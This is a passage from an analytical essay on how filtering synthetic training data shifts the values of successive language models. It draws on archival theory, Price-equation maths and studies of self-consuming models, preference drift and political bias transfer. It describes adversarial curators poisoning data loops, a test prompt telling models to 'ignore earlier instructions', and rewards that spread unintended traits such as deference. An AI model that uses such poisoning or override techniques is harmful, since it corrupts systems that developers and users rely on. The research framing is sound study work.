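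The retention rule selects what is kept, as an archive does, and the candidates it excludes aren't always the weakest. Moss and Thomas quote the historian Simon Fowler, who observed that before the First World War most Western records were created for or about the very rich or the very poor. People in between could pass through life leaving little trace. The Olmo team's preference pairs similarly leave out the middle two of every four answers, which may be the most ordinary ones.

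Next, developers decide how to mix the data they kept. Science outside mathematics and code made up only about 1.3% of DeepSeek's set for R1. Those examples survived selection but may have had little influence, like files that historians seldom open. This is the loosest of the four matches, because a mixture only sets how often training uses each example and doesn't arrange facts into a story as a historian does. The model's later writing is the closest thing to a narrative.

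Evaluations serve as the later judgements about significance. If a developer tests a model only on mathematics and code, it could get worse at comforting a bereaved person without anyone recording the loss. Trouillot's point about overlap fits training well, since a judgement about what matters comes after one model and before the next.

Small losses at each step can add up. The South African archivist Verne Harris, whom Carter quotes, says that archives preserve "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver" of all documents. For example, if 2% of a generator's candidates express doubt about the question itself, and the rule keeps them half as often as the rest, they make up about 1% of the kept data. If the developer then uses them half as often as the rest, their share falls to about 0.5%, a quarter of the original.

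### Where the comparison breaks down

Historians can notice a gap and work around it using the records that survive. Carter recommends reading records "against the grain", which means learning about people from documents that those with power over them made for their own purposes. Prison and hospital files, for instance, may contain the only surviving trace of someone the state locked up.

Trouillot does this for Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born rebel colonel. In 1802 Sans Souci kept fighting the French while better-known Black generals, including Henry Christophe, fought on the French side. Christophe later killed him, became king and lived in a palace called Sans Souci. Local guides explain that the name means "carefree", but few volunteer that it was also the colonel's name. Trouillot pieced the colonel's story together from existing sources, including the account of a French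 official whom the rebels had captured and who thought badly of him.

Archives sometimes label their gaps. The historian David Hebb, writing in Moss and Thomas's edited volume, recalls finding on the shelves of a London library a guide to a collection marked as not retained. Finding the guide led him to ask an archivist why it was still there. It turned out that in the 1970s the head of the library had ordered the collection's destruction, and the staff had quietly sent it to another repository instead.

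A training set normally has no such guide, and a model trained on it fills gaps by extending the patterns in the examples it has. For example, a rule that keeps only answers matching a reference will discard "I can't work this out," even when that accurately reports the generator's difficulty. A model trained on the remaining answers will have seen many hard problems and no admissions of defeat. When it can't solve a problem, it may give a confident wrong answer, and the user couldn't tell from that answer that the developer had discarded more candid ones.

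Historians can miss silences too. Generations of them wrote about the age of revolutions without noticing that they had left out Haiti, and their readers didn't notice either. A model may also have learned about a gap from other text, and one trained on Trouillot's work can describe the neglect of Haiti quite well. But it will rarely have been trained on anything about the candidates that its own developers discarded.

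Archivists cannot recreate the files lost in the Malawi fire, but developers who still have the generator, prompts and sampling settings can produce new candidates with much the same range of qualities as the rejected ones. The wording will usually differ, but that hardly matters for measuring how often the rule rejects a certain kind of answer.

Regeneration works less well for rare outputs. An answer that appears once in ten thousand attempts would take about ten thousand attempts, on average, to find. Regeneration also depends on access to the original model. DeepSeek drew its candidates from an intermediate model, so only someone with that model's weights could sample from it again. And regeneration doesn't work for text that people wrote. The prompts in WildChat came from real conversations, and if every copy of a discarded prompt disappeared, a generator could only imitate it. A log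 of rejected outputs can therefore be worth keeping even when regeneration is possible.

Destroying records also does not always remove all the evidence. Japan's military destroyed most of its records of the women it forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. The government later said that its investigation had found no evidence of force. Then, in January 1992, the historian Yoshimi Yoshiaki found documents in a Japanese defence institute that showed the military's involvement.

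Most records, unlike candidate training examples, are by-products of other work, as Jenkinson stressed, but the difference is partly one of degree. Captain Cook, for example, wrote the journal of his first Pacific voyage for his superiors, and it was sometimes deliberately misleading. But a developer can build selection into the source much more thoroughly, by training the generator on the outputs kept from an earlier round. What the generator can write then depends on what the developer kept before, so the two are no longer separate causes of silences.

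There is a moral difference too. Carter says that silence "implies voice", meaning that someone could have spoken. An archive that excludes a prisoner's letter excludes the prisoner, but no prisoner loses a chance to speak when a developer discards a generated letter in the style of a prisoner. If anyone was excluded, it happened earlier, when the developer chose generated letters over real ones. So training data can contain silences in Carter's full sense where developers leave out what people wrote, but "gap" is usually the more accurate word for discarded candidates. Such gaps can still harm people, because later users may get worse answers.

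### Three meanings of "hidden"

People who complain that a retention rule has hidden effects may mean any of three things. The developer may not have disclosed the rule. Nobody may have intended the effect. Or the effect may be undetectable to someone who has only the kept data. These often come apart:

| Rule | Disclosed? | Effect intended? | Detectable from what was kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's surname rule, which excluded Korean names | Yes | No | Yes, because every surname begins with F |
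| Tencent's minimum score | No | Yes | Roughly, because no surviving score falls below it |
| Tencent's preference for questions on which candidates agreed | Yes | Perhaps only in part | Probably not without the discarded candidates |
| Olmo 3's filter for "Chinese political values" | Yes | Yes | Hardly, because a generator might never have written such text |

Disclosure laws can help only with the first problem, because a developer can't disclose an effect that it hasn't noticed. Trouillot makes a similar point about historians when he writes that "effective silencing does not require a conspiracy". He accepts that most of those who neglected Haiti were sincere. Finding someone to blame probably won't remove a rule's bad effect if nobody intended it.

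Guatemala's police archive shows how different the first and third problems are. The government had denied that the archive existed. In 2004 officials investigating a report of explosives in some warehouses found about 80 million pages. That solved the problem of disclosure, but the files still didn't show plainly how the police had recorded killings during the civil war. Tamy Guberek and Margaret Hedstrom, whose study Moss and Thomas describe, counted the words that officers used for deaths, such as "homicide", "assassination" and "cadaver", in a statistical sample of the files. They compared the counts with official directives and found that changes in wording fitted each regime's policy on how visible violence should be.

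Sampling can therefore reveal a distortion that no single document shows. But Guberek and Hedstrom could compare their counts with the directives and the political history. A file of prompts and answers provides little of that context, and its readers may not know what an undistorted version would look like.

They may also see distortions that aren't there. Moss and Thomas warn that an apparent gap can reflect what the researcher expected to find. They suggest that this happened to the writer Naomi Wolf, who read "death recorded" in old London court records as evidence of dozens of executions, when judges actually used the phrase if they chose not to pronounce a death sentence. Someone who suspects a developer of political bias could make a similar mistake. If a dataset rarely mentions trade unions, a filter may have removed the mentions, or few of the prompts may have asked about work.

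### Can a model respect a refusal?

Carter's chosen silences raise a harder question for developers than for archivists. In the mid-1990s, women from an Indigenous community in South Australia opposed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island. Michael Piggott recounts in Moss and Thomas's collection that the women called the bridge a desecration but said their culture forbade them to explain why. Other Indigenous people disputed this, and a bitter national argument followed.

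An archive could respect the women's position by not collecting the explanation, and a researcher who asked for it would not get it. A developer could leave everything the women wrote or said out of the training data, but a user who asked the model about the bridge would still get an answer. Without the women's own account, the model would give more weight to newspapers, court reports and the women's opponents, or invent a plausible reason from what it had learned about other communities.

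A developer could do better by training the model to say that the community doesn't share the explanation, and to add nothing more. That requires keeping examples of such answers, which a rule favouring complete and informative responses would tend to reject. The developer also has to know about the refusal. Carter can count a refusal as resistance even if nobody notices it, but a developer can't train a model to follow a refusal they don't know about, so even a group that wanted no attention would have to make its refusal known.

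Then somebody has to decide which refusals count. Members of the same community may disagree, as the Hindmarsh Island case shows, and companies or police forces might also prefer that models say nothing about them. Carter distinguishes between protecting people with little power and hiding the misconduct of powerful people, which is a sensible starting point. It won't settle every case, since historians and journalists sometimes have good reason to write about people who would rather they didn't.

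A developer can fairly easily honour a refusal to hand over documents by not training on them. It can only partly honour a refusal to explain something, and this requires teaching the model when to stop rather than just leaving the subject out of the training data.

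## How does a retention rule change the next model, and the ones after it?

A rule that favours complete and informative answers will reject many answers that respect a community's wish not to explain itself, so the next model will learn from fewer of them. The size of the reduction depends on how common such answers were among the candidates and how often the rule keeps them compared with other answers. The same calculation works for any trait, including traits the rule's writers didn't consider.

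### One round of selection

Let *p*(*x*) be the share of candidates that consist of a particular output *x*, and let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the rule keeps it. For a strict test, such as whether a program runs correctly, *a*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. It can lie in between for a judge model whose scores vary from one reading to the next. The average of *a* over all the candidates, written E[*a*], is the overall share that the rule keeps. Among the kept outputs, *x* has the share

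*p*(*x*) *a*(*x*) / E[*a*]

so an output with twice the average chance of survival becomes twice as common.

Now let *z* be any trait that someone could score for each output, such as its length, or 1 if it defers to the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *z* is E[*z*] among the candidates and E[*az*]/E[*a*] among the kept outputs. The change is therefore

E[*az*]/E[*a*] − E[*z*] = (E[*az*] − E[*a*] E[*z*]) / E[*a*] = Cov(*a*, *z*) / E[*a*].

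The covariance, Cov(*a*, *z*), is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to survive more often, and negative if they tend to survive less often. If it is zero, the average does not change.

The formula doesn't include what the rule is meant to select for, so a rule can change other traits too. A rule that rewards thoroughness will make answers longer if thorough answers tend to be long, and more deferential if the judge tends to rate deferential answers as thorough. A developer who wants to leave a trait unchanged has to make sure that an answer's survival doesn't depend on it, and omitting the trait from the judge's instructions doesn't guarantee that. Even when the covariance between survival and a trait is zero, only the trait's average is sure to stay the same. For example, a rule that discards the shortest and longest tenth of answers may keep the average length the same while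 removing both extremes.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) summarises selection in much the same way. It models AI agents that developers copy or drop based on how the agents act, and it records only how often each action earns a reward in each situation. The paper notes that economists would call this a "reduced form", because it leaves out who evaluates the agent and by what criteria. Likewise, two developers with different intentions will keep the same data if any given output is equally likely to be kept under either developer's rule.

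The formula is part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In biology, reproductive success takes the place of *a*. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains why covariance is enough to measure selection's effect on a trait's average, even when reproductive success isn't a linear function of the trait. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends the equation to learning algorithms.

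Readers can use a published rejection rate to calculate the largest change a filter could have made. An output's chance of being kept can't exceed 1, so no trait's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/E[*a*]. The last filter that the Olmo team applied before training its larger model removed 0.6% of the examples. If 10% of those examples had some trait, its share after filtering must have been between 9.4% and 10.1%. The newer WildChat batch lost just over half its examples, so a trait that started at 10% could have ended up anywhere between 0 and 20.6%. Readers can therefore tell from the counts that a light filter barely changed the share of a common trait, but they can tell little about the effect of a heavy filter. A light filter can also remove a rare trait completely, which is presumably what the Olmo team wanted for text that identified the model as a different one.

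### An invented example

Suppose 10% of a generator's candidates defer to the user's opinion, and the rule keeps 60% of those and 40% of the rest. Of 1,000 candidates, the rule keeps 60 of the 100 that defer and 360 of the other 900. Deferential answers then make up 60 of the 420 kept, or 14.3%. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.06 − 0.42 × 0.10 = 0.018, and dividing by the overall retention rate of 0.42 gives a rise of 4.3 percentage points.

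If the next model imitates the kept data perfectly and developers apply the same rule to its answers, the calculation starts again from 14.3%. Each round multiplies the odds of deferring by 60/40, or 1.5. The table also shows the effect of mixing in reference data, a fixed set of examples in which 10% of answers defer.

| Round | No reference data | One quarter reference data | One half reference data |
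|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 13.2% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 19.6% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 25.3% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 34.7% | 16.2% |
| Long run | 100% | 40% | 16.3% |

The table depends only on the ratio of the two survival rates, so a much stricter rule that kept 6% of deferential answers and 4% of the rest would produce the same table.

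Reference data limits drift because its share of deferential answers never changes. The further the model drifts from 10%, the harder the reference examples pull it back, until the pull balances the effect of selection. The more strongly the rule selects, the more reference data a developer needs. With a ratio of 1.5, reference data has to make up more than one third of the training data, or deference could spread from almost nothing. The reference data also needs a low rate of deference. If 30% of its answers deferred, a model starting from 10% would settle at 40%, even if half of each round's data came from the reference set.

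The example assumes that the rule keeps 60% of deferential answers and 40% of the others in every round. That fits a judge who favors deference itself, but not a strict test of correctness. Suppose deferential answers pass such a test more often only because users are usually right. The first round keeps only correct answers, so a model that imitates them perfectly writes only correct answers, and the test has nothing left to reject. Deference then stays at 14.3%. In practice, developers tend to introduce harder questions, which the new model sometimes gets wrong, and selection starts again.

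### Choosing among several candidates

Many rules pick the best of several candidates instead of testing each one separately. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when each new model trains on data chosen this way. Their motivating example was Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the JourneyDB dataset collected the enlarged pictures.

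In their model, each output has a reward *r*(*x*), a number for how much the chooser likes it. The generator draws *K* candidates, and the chooser picks one, each with probability proportional to e^*r*(*x*). Between two candidates whose rewards differ by 1, the chooser picks the higher-reward one about 73% of the time. One round of choosing and retraining multiplies each output's share by a weight that depends on its reward and its likely competitors. The weight is always less than *K*, so with four candidates no output can become more than four times as common in one round.

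As *K* grows, the weight approaches e^*r*(*x*)/E[e^*r*], which is the earlier formula with e^*r* in place of *a*. So after *t* rounds, each output's share is proportional to its original share times e^(*t* × *r*(*x*)).

This matches a well-known result about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's preferences. That method maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model and its starting point. The best solution multiplies each original share by e^(*r*(*x*)/β), so *t* rounds of choosing and imitating lead to the same model as preference training with β = 1/*t*. Ten rounds therefore correspond to a β one tenth as large as one round does. The developer can produce this model without examples of bad answers and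 without a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, because imitating selected examples looks like a different task from maximising a reward.

The equivalence holds even without a chooser who has preferences. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) shows that a family of acceptance rules amounts to penalised reward maximisation, with the logarithm of an output's chance of acceptance as the reward. Under a rule that keeps the best of four, an answer at the 90th percentile of scores survives about 73% of the time and a median answer 12.5% of the time. The first is almost six times as likely to survive, although the two scores may differ very little. A developer who thinks of a filter as quality control is in effect training on a reward,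 and could work out that reward by measuring survival rates.

### Loss of variety

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^*r* rises each round by at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × Var(e^*r*) / e^*r*\*

where *r*\* is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. For large *K*, this is again the covariance formula, with e^*r* as both the trait and the survival chance. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance, so the average keeps rising until all the remaining outputs have the same reward. If the first model produced any outputs with the top reward, the loop of selecting and retraining ends with only those, in their original proportions. A thousand different poems could all survive if the judge liked them equally. If the judge liked one of them even slightly more, only that one would remain.

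Reaching that limit could take a very long time, however. If two kinds of poem differ in reward by 0.1, the odds between them shift by a factor of only 1.6 in five rounds, and it takes about 50 rounds to reach a factor of 150. Few developers will keep one rule unchanged for that long, so for most purposes the early rounds matter more than the limit. In those rounds, the theory predicts a lean toward what the judge scores highly.

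Developers can also write a rule that protects variety. One rule in Anil and colleagues' framework rejects every failing candidate and keeps one copy from each group of passing candidates with the same structure. The more duplicates an output has, the less likely each copy is to be kept. Anil and colleagues used this rule to generate stable molecules without the model producing the same few repeatedly. For language, developers would first have to decide when two answers count as the same, which is harder than comparing molecules.

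Ferbach's team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes, as intended.

A second run is closer to what developers do. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, a plausible stand-in for image quality. The rule did not refer to any class, but the ten classes became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some kinds of picture than others. In the formula's terms, confidence covaried with class. The experiment is small, but it demonstrates the central claim clearly because the team knew the exact rule and could count its side effect.

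### How much reference data is enough?

Ferbach's team repeated the confidence run with real photographs making up two thirds of each round's training data. The class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose at first and then levelled off. As in the invented example, reference data prevented the collapse without cancelling the effect of selection.

Their guarantee has a stricter condition than the experiment, applying only when selected outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training data. Each round of selection can multiply an output's share by at most *K*, so if selected data is scarce enough, the reference data dilutes even the fastest growth. With four candidates (*K* = 4) and 10% selected data, no output can become more than 1.5 times as common as in the reference data. At 20% the limit is four times, and at 25% the guarantee no longer applies. With sixteen candidates,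 it stops applying at 6.25%.

The successful run was probably well outside this range. Keeping 2,500 of 50,000 images implies about twenty candidates per choice if the team used each image once. The guarantee would then allow only 5% selected data, but the team used about 33%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a developer who exceeds it hasn't necessarily done anything unsafe. It is still useful because it shows that choosing from more candidates calls for more reference data.

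Earlier studies looked at loops without selection, in which each model trains on whatever the previous one produced. Some found severe losses of quality and variety, often called model collapse. Reference data also helps in these loops, and can keep the model near the best available fit to the original data. Once a rule selects among the outputs, the model no longer settles at that fit, because any difference in reward moves it away.

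### Judges who disagree

A single reward function describes most audiences poorly. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which the first of two judges makes each choice with probability *q*, and the second makes the rest. If the judges prefer clearly different outputs and each choice involves many candidates, both kinds of output survive, and the first judge's favourites settle at a share near *q*.

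When two judges take turns, the first judge's favourites are protected as they become scarce, because that judge still picks one on each of its turns, as long as the pool contains any. Averaging the two judges' scores would remove this protection, since it produces a single reward function and the loop returns to keeping only the highest scorers. So it matters a good deal whether a developer lets judges take turns or adds up their scores, though a brief description of a recipe might mention only that it used two judges.

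The result depends on how sharply the judges differ. Suppose *q* is 30%, and each judge scores the other's favourites at least 3 points below the best of their own. Falahati and colleagues' bounds then put the long-run share of the first judge's favourites between about 26% and 32%. If the gap is only 1 point, the lower bound falls to zero, so those favourites might disappear. Using two judges gives no protection against a taste they share, so if both prefer deferential answers, deference will rise under either of them.

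When the separation is complete, the final shares are also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' shares, each raised to the power of that side's weight. If one side has weight *q* and gets a share *s*, and the other has weight 1 − *q* and gets 1 − *s*, the product *s*^*q* × (1 − *s*)^(1 − *q*) is largest when *s* = *q*. The paper describes this as a fair compromise, but it is fair only relative to *q*, which is just how often the developer consults each judge.

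### Hostile selectors

Some of the people choosing outputs may want to damage the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. They find that the effect depends on the covariance between these attackers' rewards and ordinary users' rewards. If it is positive, as it might be when the attackers are clumsy, ordinary users' average reward still rises. If it is negative, the proof of steady improvement fails, and the reward may fluctuate instead of reaching its maximum.

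For large *K*, their equation has the same form as the one for two judges who take turns, with the hostile users as the second judge. The protection for minority tastes therefore also covers hostile users. If one user in ten is hostile and consistently prefers outputs that others dislike, those outputs could make up roughly a tenth of what the model produces indefinitely, so a developer can't rely on the majority to outvote hostile users over time.

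Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence, but their mathematics supports a weaker claim. They prove a lower bound on ordinary users' reward, and under attack that bound can fall below the reward of the real data. But the bound is loose, because it permits a loss even when the training data contains no selected outputs and hostile users can have no influence. Its failure to guarantee safety therefore doesn't show that real data fails as a defence. Adding real data does reduce the share of training examples that attackers can choose, although it doesn't make their choices harmless.

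### Preferences that follow the model

So far, the judges' tastes have stayed fixed while the model changed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users gradually come to prefer what the model shows them. They cite evidence that a biased writing assistant can shift the opinions of the people who use it. In their model, each round moves users' preferences a small step, β, toward the average features of the model's output. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty in preference training.)

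The output with the highest reward eventually dominates if users' preferences are fixed, however rare it was at the start. But if their preferences follow the model, any output can come to dominate, depending on where the model and its users begin. An output could dominate because it was common early on, and users would end up preferring it. This possibility is worrying for values, because users surveyed later would seem to approve of the result.

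The proof that one output will take over applies only in extreme cases, where users' preferences are already close to that output and it already dominates what the model produces. Its share must be at least three quarters in every case, at least seven eighths when the outputs have no features in common, and higher still when they resemble each other. The experiments started much further from these conditions. In one, users began with a preference for airplanes, and the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users began with a preference for cats, cats took over instead.

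These runs show lock-in, but they provide little evidence about the effect of changing preferences. The team set β to 0.01, so about 82% of the users' original preference remained after 20 rounds, and a completely fixed preference for airplanes would have produced much the same result. Lock-in persisted when the team varied β, which suggests that selection drives it whether or not users' tastes change.

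Reference data again makes a large difference. When 90% of each round's data came from the original photographs, the class shares stayed nearly equal whichever class users first preferred. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data the outcome is the same from any starting point, but their condition is far too strict to use as a guide. Even for very weak preferences, it allows less than one sixth of the data to be selected, and at the strength used in the experiments it would allow less than one example in ten billion. They acknowledge that its constants are worst-case.

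For fixed preferences and large *K*, they also give the final share of each output exactly. If η is the proportion of selected data, it is

(1 − η) × (reference share) × *Z* / (*Z* − η*w*)

where *w* is the output's selection weight and *Z* is the average weight in the final model. For the invented example, with η at one half and weights of 1.5 for deferential answers and 1 for the rest, this gives the same 16.3% as the table. A developer who had measured the survival rates could use the formula to estimate where a loop would end before running it.

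The reference data can include more of what selection erodes. The team wanted to keep each of four classes above an 8% target. When half the data was selected outputs and the other half was reference data spread evenly over ten classes, those four classes fell to between 5.9% and 7.7% after 20 rounds. The team then designed a reference set that contained more of what selection was eroding, taking into account that images of the protected classes cost more to collect. With this set, each protected class stayed above 8% even when two thirds of the data came from selected outputs. An evenly spread set also met the target when it made up 80% of the data, but it cost about one and a half times as much. The design works only for features that somebody has thought to protect and can measure.

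### Models that train on each other

Developers often train on other companies' outputs, as the Olmo team did with DeepSeek R1. If outputs pass in only one direction, the one-round calculation can be repeated for each developer, and the effects on the odds multiply. For example, if the first developer's rule multiplies the odds of deference by 1.5 and the second developer's rule multiplies them by 0.8, the final odds are 1.2 times the original. A later filter can therefore partly undo an earlier one's effect, or add to it, without anyone planning it.

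The results are less predictable when models train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models, each trained on a mixture of real data, its own outputs and the other model's outputs. People select some of these outputs. If both models use enough real data, the pair settles into a stable state. But increasing the share of human-selected data for one model doesn't always bring that model closer to its users' preferences, and can move it further away.

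Suppose one model writes captions for pictures and another draws pictures from captions, each training on the other's output. The people who select the captions prefer short ones. The more they select, the shorter the captions become, so the second model learns from vaguer descriptions and draws less distinct pictures. The first model then trains on those pictures, and its captions become less accurate. If the people selecting captions care more about accuracy than brevity, they may end up worse off than if they had selected less.

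Zhang and colleagues measure alignment as the average reward on a chosen set of test inputs, so whether the effect is positive or negative can also depend on those inputs. Their proofs assume strongly convex losses, where training error has a single lowest point. Large neural networks don't have such losses, though the team's experiments suggest that the pattern can still appear. The results imply only that a developer can't assume more human selection is better when its data circulates among several models.

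### What remains unproved for language models

The most important assumption is perfect fitting, meaning that each new model reproduces the kept data exactly. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), a paper on the evolution of consciousness, sets out the full Price equation, which has a second term for imperfect inheritance. In training, that term is the trait's rate in the new model minus its rate in the kept data. If 14.3% of the answers in the kept data are deferential but the new model defers in only 12% of cases, the term is −2.3 percentage points. When this term is much larger than the effect of selection, selection no longer determines the outcome. Developers usually train a model further after this stage, sometimes specifically to reduce deference, so the second term could easily be the larger one.

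A kept set can miss a rare quality by chance. A model that fit the set perfectly, reproducing only those examples, would never show that quality again. Real models can produce things that weren't in their latest training set, so they may recover some of these missing qualities.

Most of the theory also treats prompts as fixed or leaves them out. For a language model, a retention rule can change which questions remain in the data as well as how the model answers each one. Suppose half the questions are easy. On these, 20% of answers defer and the rule keeps 80% of all answers. On the hard half, 5% of answers defer and the rule keeps 20%. Within each half, the rule keeps deferring answers at the same rate as others, but deference still rises from 12.5% of all answers to 17% of the kept ones because more of the easy questions remain. A model that learned exactly how often to defer on each kind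 of question would still defer in 12.5% of cases on the original mix. A developer who calculated the covariance over all the prompts together would wrongly expect deference to increase. To avoid this, the developer can calculate it separately for each kind of prompt.

Real language models seem to adapt their strategy to the kind of prompt. An earlier controlled study found that reinforcement learning settled on the single most accurate strategy, but in *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to use different strategies for different types of problem, drawing on strategies already present in their original training data. This is a reason to doubt that a language model will collapse onto one kind of output, though it could still narrow how it answers each type of question.

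Language models also generalise, so training on one kind of answer can change others. The formula describes only the kept data, and a trait with zero covariance could still shift in the model if the network represents it together with a selected trait. A trait could also become more common in the kept data without becoming stronger in the model, since a model may learn to be thorough without learning to defer. The theory can't predict which will happen, and it is even less informative about traits that no filter can detect in the text. Answering these questions requires experiments on language models' values.

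The existing tests of the loop theory are also small. The CIFAR-10 experiments use ten classes of tiny images, and Wei and colleagues' text experiment uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on news articles in four topics. Counting airplanes or sports stories is much easier than measuring whether a chatbot defers too readily. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to current practice. It gives a formal account of which training pressures make traits more common during reinforcement learning and tests it on several training pipelines and models. But in reinforcement learning the model keeps changing while it generates its training examples, so a result there doesn't directly confirm what happens when a developer filters a dataset and trains a successor to imitate it.

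## What have experiments and incidents shown about kept outputs and values?

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unintended trait that spread through several of the company's models, which began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, staff found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but they weren't alarmed. They looked for the cause a few months later, when GPT-5.4 showed a bigger rise.

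The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful with language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as other replies, on average.

OpenAI had trained this personality by reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that suited the style. Staff compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. The percentage doesn't indicate how much higher the scores were. Nobody had meant to reward mentions of goblins, but they correlated with whatever the reward measured.

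The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

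OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training when staff found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit afresh rather than from an earlier model's kept outputs, because the old reward may still have been in use when its training began. OpenAI did not report training an otherwise identical version without the creature words, so how much the reuse contributed is unknown. It also didn't publish the rule it used to choose outputs for reuse. A fondness for goblins is a verbal habit, which is weak evidence of what a model favours when considerations conflict.

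### When the training data favour one opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied a trait closer to values and controlled the training data. They took multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and kept those on which two groups' most common answers differed. This left 200 questions for comparing groups by party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. For each comparison they built eleven training sets, in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points.

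The team trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters along five paths, all of which began with supervised fine-tuning. One path ended there. Another added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. A third added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several sampled answers. The last two used both methods, in opposite orders.

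The team scored each model by dividing the number of questions on which it gave one group's majority answer by the number on which it gave either group's. If a model mirrored its data, a set with 70% of one group's answers would produce a score of about 70%. On questions that the training covered, all five paths tended to make models favour the majority group more strongly than their data did. In the Price equation, the term for imperfect inheritance would therefore act in the same direction as selection, so a calculation that assumes perfect imitation would underestimate how far a model drifts.

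Models also shifted on questions that the training hadn't covered. Their scores changed with the mixture when one group supplied 30% to 70% of the examples, then levelled off. A rule that favoured one side's answers about taxes could therefore change a model's answers on other topics.

Amplification was weakest on the two paths that ended with GRPO and stronger after supervised fine-tuning alone or when DPO came last. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the mixture. Adding general task data didn't remove the effect, presumably because those data contained no opposing opinions. This suggests that reference data must cover a trait to hold it steady.

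### Can later training reverse a preference?

Liu's team also tried to undo the preferences they had created. They started with eleven versions of one Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats' answers ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, using a mixture between 40% and 60%, could bring every version back to equal agreement.

DPO worked less well. A balanced training set left the models close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. On paths that included GRPO, no mixture restored balance for some of the models. GRPO updates a model using differences among its own samples, so it probably provides little training signal once the model gives the same answer every time.

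Two models with the same final score could differ in how easily their preference was reversed. The team told models that favoured Democratic answers to ignore earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer. Among models with two stages of training, this flipped 39% of answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, 14% if it had already favoured Democrats, and 2% if it had favoured Republicans. But when the team partly undid the last stage's changes to the model's weights, the models that had first favoured Republicans reverted on 59% of answers, compared with 1% for models that had favoured Democrats throughout. So a developer who corrects a skewed model with more training may get the right score while the old preference remains fairly easy to restore.

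The last experiment used these models as teachers. For each teacher, the team collected answers to 5,000 questions from each of three task sets, covering common sense, exam subjects and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for political or religious opinions. The team then trained three smaller student models on the answers, two of them from different model families. In every combination, students whose teacher favoured one group agreed with that group more than students of the opposite teacher did. Other researchers use the term "subliminal learning" for this kind of transfer through unrelated data.

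Liu and colleagues set the mixture directly and didn't test a filter. A filter that kept one group's answers more often than the other's could produce the same mixtures. But it would probably also change the length, difficulty and topics of the examples, which could add to the effect or offset it. Survey answers are a limited measure, because a model can pick one side's answers in a questionnaire without acting on them elsewhere. Scores on the team's tests of general ability and social bias didn't consistently change with the opinion mixture, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the effect.

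### Earlier studies of bias in data loops

The idea that models amplify an imbalance and pass it on is older than these experiments. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) imagine photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". If it labels as many photographs as the dataset holds, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 83%. A model that draws its labels at random in the original proportions leaves the share at 67%.

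This example has no filter, but always taking the likeliest answer has much the same effect as generating many candidates and keeping the most typical. Liu's team checked whether this explained their result. The amplification remained when they used the models' full answer probabilities instead of only the top answer, so learning itself had exaggerated the imbalance.

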